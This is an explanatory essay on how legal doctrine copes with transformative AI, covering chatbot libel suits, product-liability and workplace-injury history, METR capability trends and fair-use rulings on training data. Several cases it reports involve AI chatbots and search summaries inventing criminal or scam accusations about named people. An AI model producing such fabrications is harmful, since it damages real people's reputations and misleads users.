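# Why conventional legal analysis struggles with transformative AI

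## How do lawyers analyse a new technology, and what is different about transformative AI?

Conventional legal analysis means deciding a legal question by fitting facts into existing categories, using precedent, statutes and accepted methods of interpretation. Lawyers also call it doctrinal analysis, after doctrine, the rules, tests and categories that courts have built up in one field of law. Judges use it to write opinions and practising lawyers use it to advise clients. Nearly all of them start with it when a new technology arrives, whether the motor car or the chatbot.

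A statute is a law passed by a legislature. Common law is the law that judges make by deciding cases. It still supplies much of the law on contracts and accidental injuries in the United States, England and other countries that adopted the English system. Past decisions serve as precedent, which later courts must or may follow in similar cases. Only the holding can bind them, not a judge's passing remarks. The holding is the court's answer to the legal question it had to settle to decide the case. Germany and most of continental Europe rely on codes instead of common law, though German judges also argue from earlier decisions.

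Laws differ in how much they settle in advance. "No faster than 55 mph" is a rule, so drivers know beforehand what it requires and a police officer can apply it with a radar gun. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, and a court works out what it requires after the accident by asking what a careful driver would have done. Standards adapt more easily to new machines, but a court applying one needs something to compare the defendant's conduct with, and for a new machine there may be no settled practice yet.

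### The steps

A lawyer facing a new technology goes through roughly five steps, often doubling back when one of them fails.

1. Classify the facts. Is this a sale, a trespass, a publication? The category determines which field of law applies.
2. Find the statute or precedent that governs the category.
3. Where nothing covers the new thing by name, reason by analogy: which earlier thing does it resemble, in the respects that matter?
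4. Apply the rule or standard, element by element, to the facts that the parties can prove.
5. Choose a remedy, usually damages (money) or an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it.

Much of the argument happens at the third step. In *Structuring Techlaw*, the law professors Crootof and Ard (2021) discuss a 1916 Montana case about whether a statute requiring the forfeiture of wagons used to carry liquor into prohibited areas also covered cars. A judge who looks only at the word "wagon" will say no, while one who looks at the statute's purpose, stopping the liquor, could say yes. The court decided that the statute did not cover cars. Crootof and Ard advise looking for the characteristics that matter to the particular legal question. The fact that a car and a wagon both have four wheels may matter under a law on axles but is irrelevant under a speed limit, so the right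 analogy can change from one statute to the next.

The choice of analogy can decide the case. In 2014 the US Supreme Court considered Aereo, a company that rented small antennas to subscribers so they could watch broadcast television over the internet. Aereo's lawyers compared the service to a home antenna and video recorder, which earlier cases had allowed. The majority compared it to cable television and found that it infringed copyright. The dissenting justices compared it to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card.

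### A false accusation from a chatbot

Suppose a chatbot's answers falsely describe a named person as a criminal. Lawyers can classify this fairly easily, because the facts look like defamation, which is a false statement, communicated to somebody else, that damages a reputation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, counts nine defamation claims over AI output filed in US courts by June 2026.

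An American lawyer must then overcome Section 230, a federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that "another information content provider" supplied. Because of this law, people cannot sue a search engine for linking to a libellous page. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) sets out the argument that AI text falls outside this protection because the company's own software assembled the words. It adds that immunity for AI text would leave the victim with nobody to sue, whereas the victim of an ordinary web post can at least try to sue its author.

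The fullest example of the analogy step comes from Germany. In May 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled on two publishing companies' complaint about Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with search results (LG München I, 2026). The summaries associated the publishers with scams and subscription traps, apparently because the system had confused them with other firms. Earlier decisions by Germany's highest civil court offered two comparisons. A search engine operator need not check the pages it links to until somebody reports an obvious violation, because the search engine could not function otherwise. The operator is responsible in principle for autocomplete suggestions, but generally only once it knows of the problem.

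The Munich judges found neither comparison close enough, because an overview composes its own answer, this one drew a connection that none of the linked pages contained, and people can search the web without it. The judges turned to press law, where a publisher is liable for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article would correct it, because some readers read only the front page. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that, under German law, this moved Google from "indirect interferer", liable only after notice, to "direct interferer", liable for its own content.

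Two American cases show the fourth step, and they came out differently. One is Walters v. OpenAI, which Bloomberg Law, in *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025), described as apparently the first suit over a chatbot's defamatory output. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary wrongly stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, stood accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. According to Eric Goldman's blog, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Walters failed on three separate grounds:

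- The journalist knew that ChatGPT invents things, had seen the warnings, and within 90 minutes knew that the accusation was false, so a reasonable reader in that position would not have taken it as fact.
- Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault.
- Walters admitted to having suffered no actual damages.

The ruling on fault shows how a legal standard can be weak when the technology is new. Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. Eric Goldman points out on his blog that OpenAI more or less sets the practice of its own industry, so it will probably always meet the standard.

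The other case is still running. Robert Starbuck, an activist and filmmaker, sued Google over 22 outputs from August to October 2025 that contained invented accusations of sexual assault, criminal convictions and more. In July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court, in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), refused to dismiss the claim. The judge wrote of a "new frontier" for defamation law but decided the motion on established cases. Walters had lost after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas at this earlier stage the court had to take Starbuck's allegations as true, including that Starbuck had repeatedly warned Google. The court did not find Google liable. Nor did it decide whether AI output can be defamatory, the most novel question, because Google had assumed for the purposes of the motion that it can.

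Starbuck's complaint relied partly on a figure produced by Google's AI, 2,843,917 users, to show that other people had read the accusations. Google objected that Starbuck could hardly accuse the system of fabrication and then rely on its output. The court allowed the figure for now because a complaint in Delaware only has to describe something possible.

The Munich court issued an interim injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, such an order would probably be harder to get in the United States, where plaintiffs usually seek damages. The courts also disagree about warnings. The Georgia judge gave weight to OpenAI's disclaimers, while the Munich judges were not persuaded by Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly. Courts have similar disagreements about newspapers, and the old method has mostly worked for chatbot libel.

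### Apply, extend or write anew

Once lawyers have found where existing law is uncertain, someone has to choose a response. Hopster and Maas (2023) list three in *The technology triad*. A legal system can apply its existing rules, for example by treating autonomous weapons as weapons. It can extend or modify a rule, for example by applying US copyright law to a copying method invented after Congress passed the law. Or it can write new rules, such as the European Union's AI Act. Crootof and Ard group applying and extending together as "stretching" the law, and add another, rare response, which is to rebuild the whole regulatory regime. Stretching a rule and writing a new one are hard to separate, because a common-law court that extends a rule by analogy in effect makes a new rule for later cases.

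Their example of a driverless car under a speed limit shows why the choice is hard. Whether the limit applies to the car is a question about what the law is, while whether it should apply depends on the limit's purpose. If the limit exists because human drivers react slowly, it may be pointless for a computer, but if it exists to save fuel, it makes as much sense as before. A third question is who should decide. A court can extend the limit but has no general power to make law, a legislature has that power but less expertise than an agency, and a road-safety agency may know little about robots. People often talk past each other because they are asking different questions, such as whether Uber drivers are employees and whether it would be fair to treat them as employees.

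Hopster and Maas also distinguish between first-order and second-order problems. A first-order problem is a new problem that can be settled by applying existing rules. A second-order problem casts doubt on the existing rules or categories themselves. For example, how the laws of war apply to an autonomous weapon is a first-order problem. But if such weapons leave no human responsible for a killing, as some philosophers argue, laws that presuppose a responsible person may not fit at all, which is a second-order problem.

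Chatbot libel seems to contain some of each. An American public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. When the defendant is a company, courts look for that state of mind in the people responsible for the publication. Presumably nobody at Google read the sentences about Starbuck before users did, but his complaint alleges that people there knew about them after the warnings. That argument could work for an error that keeps recurring. When a false sentence appears once, to one user, there may be no human state of mind to examine, and it is less clear that the actual-malice test makes sense.

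### What "transformative" adds

Transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term spread through the American grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, where Holden Karnofsky used it in this sense in 2016. Because the definition concerns effects on society, no test of a single model can establish that it has been met. Hopster and Maas thought in 2023 that an impact on this scale was possible, and that even without further technical progress the spread of existing systems would change society extensively.

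AI models have continued to improve. METR, an organisation that evaluates them, reported in November 2026 that public models had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. People also encounter AI without seeking it out. In January 2026, an ordinary German web search for a publisher's name and the word for "scam" returned an AI-written verdict on the publisher's honesty.

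Four features separate the transformative case from a libel suit.

Speed is the most familiar difference. Starbuck first complained to Google in December 2023, about a chatbot called Bard. Within two months Google had merged Bard into a newer product, but a court did not rule on the first motion until July 2026. Writers on technology law use the term "pacing problem" for the claim that technology changes faster than law can respond.

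The breadth of AI's effects is awkward because a court takes one dispute at a time, usually within one field of law, while AI is changing many fields at once. This is why Liu, Maas and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, object to handling AI domain by domain.

Irreversibility matters at the remedy stage because damages and injunctions work much less well once a change has set in. The harm to the Munich publishers could be undone, and by the time of the judgment a search brought up a different overview, which warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm of a similar name. But Crootof and Ard quote David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology, as saying that by the time a technology's bad effects show, the technology is often so woven into the economy that controlling it is extremely hard.

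The last feature is that some actors are not human. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions with limited human direction. Companies are also non-human actors, and the law has dealt with them for centuries, but when a court needs to know what a company intended, it looks at what the people in the company intended. When an AI agent acts, there may be no person who intended the action.

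None of the four is new by itself. Railways changed many industries at once, and nuclear weapons can do harm that no court can repair. But having all four together, within a few years, may be new.

Scholars differ on whether the difficulty lies more in the technology or in the law. Hopster and Maas lean towards the technology, as they think AI will very likely disturb the legal and ethical categories that people would use to judge it. Crootof and Ard put the difficulty mostly in the law. They see little special about new technologies, which they think raise the same uncertainties as earlier ones about what a law covers, whether it still serves its purpose and who may change it. They also hold that most existing law fits most new technologies most of the time.

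Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and criticises the demand for new law. Dickinson argues that the general law of injury, contract and fraud is as ready for AI as it was for earlier inventions. Legislators who rush to regulate cannot know enough to do it well, on this account, so they write rules that date quickly and favour the big companies that helped shape them. The libel cases support this position, but they involve an identifiable victim, defendant and statement. It is harder to see what the general law offers where those are missing.

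It is also possible that the technology and the law are both manageable, and that people expect the wrong thing of legal analysis. Legal analysis developed to settle disputes between parties. The Munich court could order Google to stop making eight kinds of claim about one publisher, but the case did not cover whether search engines should write answers at all. Anyone who wants that settled would have to go to a legislature.

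## Can the law simply catch up, as it did with earlier technologies?

Dickinson thinks that asking a legislature for new law on AI is probably a mistake. *Law Proofing the Future* is the fullest recent defence of the view that existing law is enough, and it draws heavily on the history of earlier inventions.

### The case for leaving the law alone

The law professor Richard Epstein defended this position in *The Static Conception of the Common Law* (1980), arguing that the basic rules on property, contract and injury should stay the same while society changes around them. If the rules are stable, people know their rights and duties and can adapt to change themselves. Epstein accepted that some rules become outdated, but thought that lawyers were far too quick to cite changing conditions as a reason to change the law. He later wrote that the Roman law of contract would still serve with "a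 little refurbishing at the edges".

In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a conference on internet law that the subject made about as much sense as a "law of the horse". Many court cases involve horses, because people sell them, race them and get kicked by them. He thought that a student who collected those cases would learn less than one who studied the general law of sales and injuries.

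Dickinson applies the same reasoning to AI. A wrong usually consists of what one person does to another, whatever the tool, so robbing someone with a sword is the same wrong as robbing them with a 3D-printed gun. Defamation law has also never required a human author. Dickinson cites a 1983 Georgia case on a phone company's liability for libel after its directory printed a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". Tricking website customers with fake countdown timers is ordinary deception, which fraud law and the Federal Trade Commission Act already cover.

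Self-driving cars are harder, as Dickinson admits. Suppose a car swerves to avoid an obstacle that is not there and hits another vehicle, and nobody can tell whether the cause was the code, the training data or some interaction between the car's systems. A court has several options:

- It can leave the loss with the victim, who may have insurance.
- It can impose strict liability, which means that the manufacturer pays without proof of fault.
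- It can presume carelessness from the accident itself. In 2013 a federal court let claims over Toyotas that accelerated by themselves go ahead, although the plaintiff's expert could not identify a precise software bug.
- It can compare the AI's safety record with the average for everyone who does the same task, human or machine, as the law professor Mihailis Diamantis has proposed.

Dickinson does not choose among them, although the choice determines who pays. Knowing that older legal tools exist does not let anyone predict which one a court will apply.

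Dickinson's first objection to legislators stepping in is that they cannot know enough. This "knowledge problem" comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the facts needed to run an economy are scattered among millions of people, many of whom could not put what they know into words. To regulate driverless cars well, a legislature would need to understand the sensors and know how much risk people in each town will accept for a faster journey. Dickinson adds that scientists have studied alcohol for a century and still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, so legislators have little hope of writing wise rules for generative AI.

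That is a good reason not to write detailed rules about how a model should work, but a weaker objection to laws that make companies report what they know. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, studied how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR's staff see internal evidence, then redacted most of what they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A lawsuit might force a company to disclose such evidence, but only after somebody had a claim.

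Dickinson would probably question the reporting law because a company it would regulate is proposing it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls for laws that require AI labs to publish such measurements. Dickinson's next argument is about regulatory capture, the tendency of an industry to gain control of the rules that govern it. A company has far more at stake in each clause of a bill than the average voter does. With AI, legislators must also ask the companies how the technology works. Dickinson's example is California's 2018 privacy law. Legislators passed it in a hurry to head off a stricter ballot initiative, and some of its language came from lobbyists and industry insiders. In its own assessment, the state expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the costs. Dickinson grants that the law still gave users real rights.

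Courts have this problem too. A company that faces many similar suits can settle the ones it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win, so the precedents tend to favour it. The law professor Marc Galanter described this advantage in 1974.

The last argument is that rules ossify, or become too hard to change. A US agency that wants to issue a rule must produce cost-benefit analyses, answer public comments and prepare for a court challenge, so agencies issue fewer rules and seldom revise old ones. Statutes can also become hard to change. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to deal with hackers, making it an offence to "exceed authorized access" to certain government computers. A 1996 amendment extended the Act to practically every computer on the internet. Employers and prosecutors could then argue that an employee who checked personal email at work had broken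 federal law. The Supreme Court did not narrow the Act until 2021, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for private reasons.

The story supports Dickinson's point that a statute about a technology can age badly. It gives less support to the claim that courts should adapt the law instead, because they took 25 years after the amendment to fix the problem, and the Supreme Court decision that fixed it was split six to three.

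Dickinson does not oppose all new law. It should be rare, modest and general, and it should normally come after somebody has shown harm.

### If AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, give a different reason for patience in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect AI's effects to be large but slow to arrive. A new AI method has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Factories took about forty years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the flow of work. In medicine and other risky fields, caution and existing regulation slow adoption further.

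If they are right, the speed of adoption is what matters to lawyers, and courts and legislatures have decades to respond. AI would then differ much less from the inventions the law has already adapted to.

The law has less time to catch up when AI is added to something people already use. Google added AI Overviews to its search page, and everyone who searched got them, so German publishers faced the summaries without the delay that a hospital committee's review or a factory redesign would cause. Legislators and courts may therefore have had only about thirty weeks to consider AI search summaries, compared with perhaps thirty years for AI surgeons.

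### Coaches, factories and aircraft

We can check the historical claim that the law caught up with earlier technologies, including how long it took, who changed the rule and who bore the losses in the meantime.

Product liability is the best example for Dickinson's view. In Winterbottom v. Wright (1842), an English mail coach broke down and threw its driver from the seat, leaving him lame. Wright had a contract with the Postmaster General to keep the coach in repair. The judges dismissed the driver's suit because he had no contract with Wright. One of them, Lord Abinger, warned of "absurd and outrageous consequences" if people outside a contract could sue over it. American courts followed this rule but made exceptions for things dangerous by nature, starting in New York in 1852 with a mislabeled jar of poison.

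New York's highest court finally set the rule aside in a case about a car, MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co. (1916). Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer, and a wheel with defective wooden spokes collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from a supplier and failed to inspect it properly. The court held Buick liable although MacPherson had no contract with it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that the exception for poison covered anything that becomes dangerous if made carelessly, and that precedents from the age of the stage coach "do not fit the conditions of travel to-day". The court made this change without a legislature, and Cardozo could even say that the principle had stayed the same and only the things it applied to had changed, which is close to Epstein's idea of a static common law.

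But 74 years separate the two cases, and the change came even later in some places. Britain's House of Lords reached a similar result in 1932, and the highest court of Massachusetts did so in 1946. Until then, an injured user could often sue only the shop or dealer, who had usually done nothing careless. Users and their families bore most of the losses.

The law handled industrial injury less well. In 1842, the highest court of Massachusetts ruled against Nicholas Farwell, a railway engineer who lost a hand after another employee left a switch in the wrong position. The court held that the railway did not have to pay for one worker's carelessness towards another, because wages already included something for the risk. Workers also lost their cases if they had known of a danger and stayed in the job, or if they had been slightly careless themselves. Courts applied general-purpose law to the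 new technology case by case, as Dickinson recommends, for about seventy years. The investigator Crystal Eastman studied 526 deaths at work in a single year around Pittsburgh and found that employers had paid about half of the families $100 or less, roughly the price of a funeral.

Legislatures made the decisive change. Germany set up compulsory accident insurance in 1884, Britain passed a compensation act in 1897, and most American states followed between 1911 and 1920. Under these laws an injured worker gets a fixed payment whoever was at fault, and in return generally gives up the right to sue the employer. Courts at first resisted. New York's highest court struck down the state's compulsory scheme on March 24, 1911, ruling that it took employers' property without proof of fault. The next day a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in Manhattan killed 146 people. New York had to amend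 its constitution before trying again, and the US Supreme Court upheld the new scheme in 1917.

A follower of Epstein could answer that the judges in Farwell's case departed from general law, under which employers normally pay for harm their employees carelessly cause. Some large companies had also begun to offer accident plans before legislatures passed the statutes. Both points are fair, but neither the general rule nor the company plans helped the families in Pittsburgh.

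With aircraft, the old general rule was the obstacle. A medieval maxim held that whoever owns land owns the air above it up to the heavens, so every flight was in theory a series of trespasses. In 1926 Congress declared a public right to fly through navigable airspace. The Supreme Court addressed low flights over private land in United States v. Causby (1946). Thomas and Tinie Causby kept chickens near an airfield in North Carolina that military planes used during the war. The planes came in 67 feet above their house, as many as ten frightened chickens a day died by flying into walls, and the Causbys gave up the chicken business. The Court said that the ancient maxim "has no place in the modern world", but that flights so low and so frequent amounted to taking the Causbys' property, for which the government had to pay.

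Dickinson's history is mostly about legislators who burdened new machines with silly rules, such as a New York law that kept women from operating lifts before seven in the morning. In aviation, a federal statute protected the industry from the common law. Legislation did more than the courts in two of these three areas, at least on the central question.

In all three cases, society could tolerate the wait, even if the victims could not, because the people harmed could be identified and money could make up for some of the harm. The delay also did not prevent anyone from changing the rule later. New York could compensate injured workers in 1917 as easily as in 1870, since the railways and factories did not have to change. Any such list is also somewhat selective, because lawyers tend to retell the episodes that the law eventually resolved.

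### Two problems with waiting

Larry Downes, a writer on technology and business, argued in 2009 that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Dickinson accepts that this pacing problem exists. Lawmakers who face it either act without the facts or do nothing, and Dickinson concludes that they should leave most of the work to courts and to broad standards such as reasonable care.

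The Collingridge dilemma resembles the pacing problem but has a different cause. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) argues that early on, when people can still change a technology easily, they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it may be too entrenched to control. A parliament that could pass a statute in an afternoon would have no pacing problem, but it would still face the Collingridge dilemma because the information it needs appears only as the technology spreads.

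Dickinson's default is "permissionless innovation", a principle from the policy writer Adam Thierer under which a new technology is lawful until it demonstrably causes harm. This avoids the first half of the dilemma, because nobody has to predict harms in advance, but it accepts the second half. That may work well where the remedy is compensation, as it did in the long run with cars, but it works poorly where the remedy would mean withdrawing or redesigning something a whole economy has come to rely on.

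Collingridge advised keeping technologies flexible, introducing them in small steps and leaving decisions decentralised, so that people notice mistakes early, before they do much harm. This fits much of what Dickinson says about trial and error. But someone has to keep the steps small, and a company racing its competitors has little reason to do so.

### How much AI changes during a lawsuit

Walters's suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2023, took almost two years to reach a judgment in the trial court. Two years is a reasonable rough estimate for a civil suit that reaches a trial court judgment without an appeal.

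*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that AI models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes half the time. At that rate, time horizons double about 6.7 times in two years, which is roughly a hundredfold increase. If the trend held, the time horizon of the best public models would rise from 27 hours when a suit was filed in November 2026 to around 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work, when the court gave judgment two years later.

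Legislation is slower. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026, more than 63 months after the proposal. The first draft had no specific rules for such models, and legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, which is slower than the current rate. Even at that slower rate, the horizon would have grown about 500-fold in 63 months.

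The trend seems fairly solid as a description of the benchmark. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Over two years, though, a 10% change in the doubling time either way would turn the factor of 100 into something between 67 and 170. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

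It is more doubtful that the benchmark describes real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of ways in which its original tasks were unrealistic: a computer could score all of them, none involved other agents, and few penalised mistakes. METR has since added more open-ended tasks, and the models did worse on some of them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. The results did not surprise Kapoor, who co-wrote the "normal technology" essay.

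OpenAI's figures from its own research support the same conclusion. In October 2026, its agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The horizon on real work inside a leading lab was therefore roughly three hours, about a tenth of METR's top figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that the gap between the forecasts and actual use is widening. But success on OpenAI's tasks of four to eight hours rose quickly over the same seven months, from 13% to 35%.

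Shortages of chips, power or money could slow the trend, while AI could accelerate it by speeding up its own development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of AI.

These numbers don't measure legal novelty. If a model with a horizon of 2,700 hours falsely accused someone of embezzlement, the case would raise the same legal questions as Walters's claim, and a court could apply the same tests. Compensation is for a past injury, so it matters little to the victim that the defendant's product has since changed.

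The delay does more damage to the parts of a judgment meant to guide future conduct. An injunction may describe a product that the company has already replaced. A ruling on reasonable care describes what a careful developer would have done two years earlier, when models could do much less and probably needed less supervision, but companies read it to find out what they must do now. The problem is smaller for broad standards than for detailed rules, as Dickinson says, but what a broad standard requires still depends on past cases.

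### Is speed the wrong thing to worry about?

Some legal scholars think the discussion of pace starts from the wrong question. Kaminski and Jones (2024), in *Constructing AI Speech*, object to asking whether AI "disrupts" the law, because the question treats law as something that can only react. In their account, law and technology shape each other, and each field of law interprets the same machine differently. Free speech law struggles with a chatbot because it was built around human speakers with intentions, while consumer protection law deals with businesses and their customers and does not require the chatbot to have intended anything. A problem that seems to come from a new technology may instead come from the choice of which field of law to apply.

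Solow-Niederman (2026), in *AI and Doctrinal Collapse*, also attributes the strain on the law less to the speed of AI development than to the way lawmakers long ago divided the law on data into separate fields, which lets companies use one field against another. OpenAI, for example, has argued that neither copyright nor privacy law restricts its use of training data because the data are public, but has also refused to disclose the data on the grounds that they are confidential. Courts would face the same two arguments even if they ruled faster. Solow-Niederman calls the underlying blurring of copyright and privacy law doctrinal collapse.

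The history above gives this objection some support. The judges in Winterbottom's case knew that coaches broke and people got hurt, but they refused the claim because they feared that liability would have no clear limit. The judges in Farwell's case made a similar choice about who should carry the risks of railways. The seventy years of apparent lag were partly the result of policy, which favoured the railways and manufacturers. Leaving AI to existing law is also a decision about who pays in the meantime.

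I do not think the objection disposes of speed altogether, however.

 

Speed still matters because judges who reason by analogy need earlier cases to reason from. When Cardozo wrote in 1916, New York's courts had spent 64 years on the exception for dangerous things. They had moved from the mislabelled poison to a badly built scaffold, an exploding bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn, and the products had changed slowly enough for each decision to inform the next. By the time the Georgia court ruled on Walters's claim, OpenAI had replaced the version of ChatGPT that invented the accusation.

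## Why do precedents give conflicting answers about AI?

When Cardozo ruled for Donald MacPherson against Buick, the court's chief judge, Willard Bartlett, reached the opposite result from the same New York precedents. Cardozo read them as covering anything that careless work makes dangerous, while Bartlett thought they covered only things dangerous by nature, such as poison. Bartlett pointed out that a bad wheel on a car doing eight miles an hour was no worse than one on a carriage at the same speed. The judges disagreed about which facts in the old poison case had mattered, though neither had misread the precedents.

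### How legal analogy works

Sunstein (2021), in *Analogical Reasoning*, divides the method into five steps, which Buick's case can illustrate.

1. The earlier case has certain features. A supplier mislabelled a jar, a stranger to the contract was hurt, and the jar held poison.
2. The new case shares some of them. A manufacturer failed to inspect a wheel and a stranger to the contract was hurt, but the thing was a car.
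3. The law treated the earlier case in a certain way: the supplier had to pay.
4. Some principle explains why.
5. If the principle covers the new case too, the court treats it the same way.

Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, calls the fourth step the crucial one and the most difficult. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated the difficulty with a father who takes off his hat as he enters a church and tells his son to do the same. The boy still doesn't know whether it matters which hand he uses, how fast he moves, or whether he puts the hat back on inside. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), which compares judges with AI models, recounts that Sunstein conceded the point in *On Analogical Reasoning* (1993). Any two things are alike and different in countless ways, so a judge needs a theory of which likenesses count, and analogy cannot supply one.

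Legal theorists disagree about where the theory comes from. Ronald Dworkin wanted judges to discard the principles that fit the precedents badly, then choose the remaining one that shows the law in its best moral light. Sunstein prefers narrow principles close to the facts, because people who disagree about justice can still agree that two cases are alike. Larry Alexander (1996), in *Bad Beginnings*, dismisses the idea of a special legal kind of analogy as a fantasy. Schauer and Spellman (2017), in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, defend the idea on psychological grounds, arguing that training and past cases let experienced lawyers perceive the relevant similarity, much as experts in other fields do.

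If Schauer and Spellman are right, judges should draw analogies much more reliably in areas where they have seen hundreds of disputes than in areas where they have seen only a few. Copyright judges in 2025 had decades of experience with photocopiers, search engines and video recorders, but almost none with language models.

### Teaching a model and teaching a child

US copyright law generally forbids copying a book without permission, but it allows "fair use". Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for it. The first factor includes whether the use is "transformative", which means roughly that it does something new with the work instead of replacing it.

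In August 2024 three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It trained its models on selections from both collections. On June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in his *Order on Fair Use* that the training was fair use.

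The authors compared training a model on their books to using the books to teach a person to read and write, and argued that they should be able to forbid it. Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that an author can charge for a copy of a book, but that it would be "unthinkable" to make readers pay each time they remembered a passage or drew on it in their own writing.

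The plaintiffs then argued that computers should not be free to do whatever people do. They cited a Delaware ruling against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search engine on a competitor's material. Alsup declined to follow that ruling because Ross's system did not write anything new. He preferred a 2014 New York ruling in favour of two legal publishers, and thought its facts were much closer to those of an AI tool that produces new legal writing. But those publishers had put lawyers' briefs into searchable databases, which arguably resemble Ross's search engine more than Claude.

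The best-known passage concerns the fourth factor, harm to the market. The authors said that models like Claude would cause an explosion of competing books. Alsup assumed that this was true but decided that it did not matter, comparing their complaint to one about "training schoolchildren to write well". In his view, the Copyright Act exists to encourage original works and does not protect authors against competition.

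Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided a similar case. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. In his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Chhabria called Alsup's analogy "inapt". He wrote that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" building a product with which one person can generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, attacks the analogy on the same ground in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*.

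Both judges found the training highly transformative, and neither had evidence that users could get a meaningful amount of the authors' text out of the model. Both also held that authors have no right to the fees they might have earned by licensing books for training. But they disagreed about how scale affects the classroom comparison.

Suppose a writing teacher has 30 pupils and three of them eventually publish a novel, each after months or years of work. One person with a capable model might produce three novels in an afternoon. Under Alsup's principle, this difference has no legal importance, because competition is not the kind of harm that copyright law prevents, however many rivals there are. Chhabria started from the principle that copyright exists to preserve people's incentive to create, so under his approach the number of rivals may decide the case. The judges could therefore agree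 on every fact about classrooms and models and still disagree about the analogy between them.

Alsup and Chhabria also drew different lessons from the same precedent. In 1992 the federal appeals court that covers California let a games company, Accolade, copy Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console, although those games would compete with Sega's. Alsup cited the case for the idea that copyright does not protect against competition. Chhabria replied that Accolade's games had gained nothing from the creative part of Sega's code, whereas Llama writes better because the books it learned from are well written.

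Meta won anyway. Chhabria thought "market dilution", the flooding of a market with AI-written substitutes, would often defeat a company's defence, but the thirteen authors had barely mentioned it. He said they had left unanswered whether Llama itself, and not just some other model, could write such books, whether the books would compete with a comedian's memoir, how many sales they would take, and how much of the harm would remain if Meta had trained Llama without copyrighted books. He added that his ruling affected only these authors, who had "made the wrong arguments".

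Alsup and Chhabria also disagreed about piracy, and that disagreement turned out to be worth far more money. Alsup treated Anthropic's pirated library as a separate use that needed its own justification, partly because the company meant to keep the files forever, and sent that part of the case to trial. Chhabria treated Meta's downloading as part of the training. According to the summary in the US Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, he found that the use of pirate libraries was relevant but did not "move the needle". Some of the difference comes from the facts of the two cases, but a company planning to train a model in July 2025 would have had trouble advising its engineers about using pirated copies.

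European courts have disagreed about a more basic question, whether a trained model contains copies of the works. Alsup had assumed that it does. In November 2025, in a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images, the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store the pictures. A week later the regional court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of German song lyrics they had memorised. The laws and the evidence differed, so the judgments are not strictly contradictory, but a developer that operates in both countries has to take account of both.

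### The appeals

A ruling by a US federal trial judge does not bind any other judge, even one on the same court. Only the Supreme Court and the regional appeals courts set binding precedent, and an appeals court's precedent binds only the trial courts below it.

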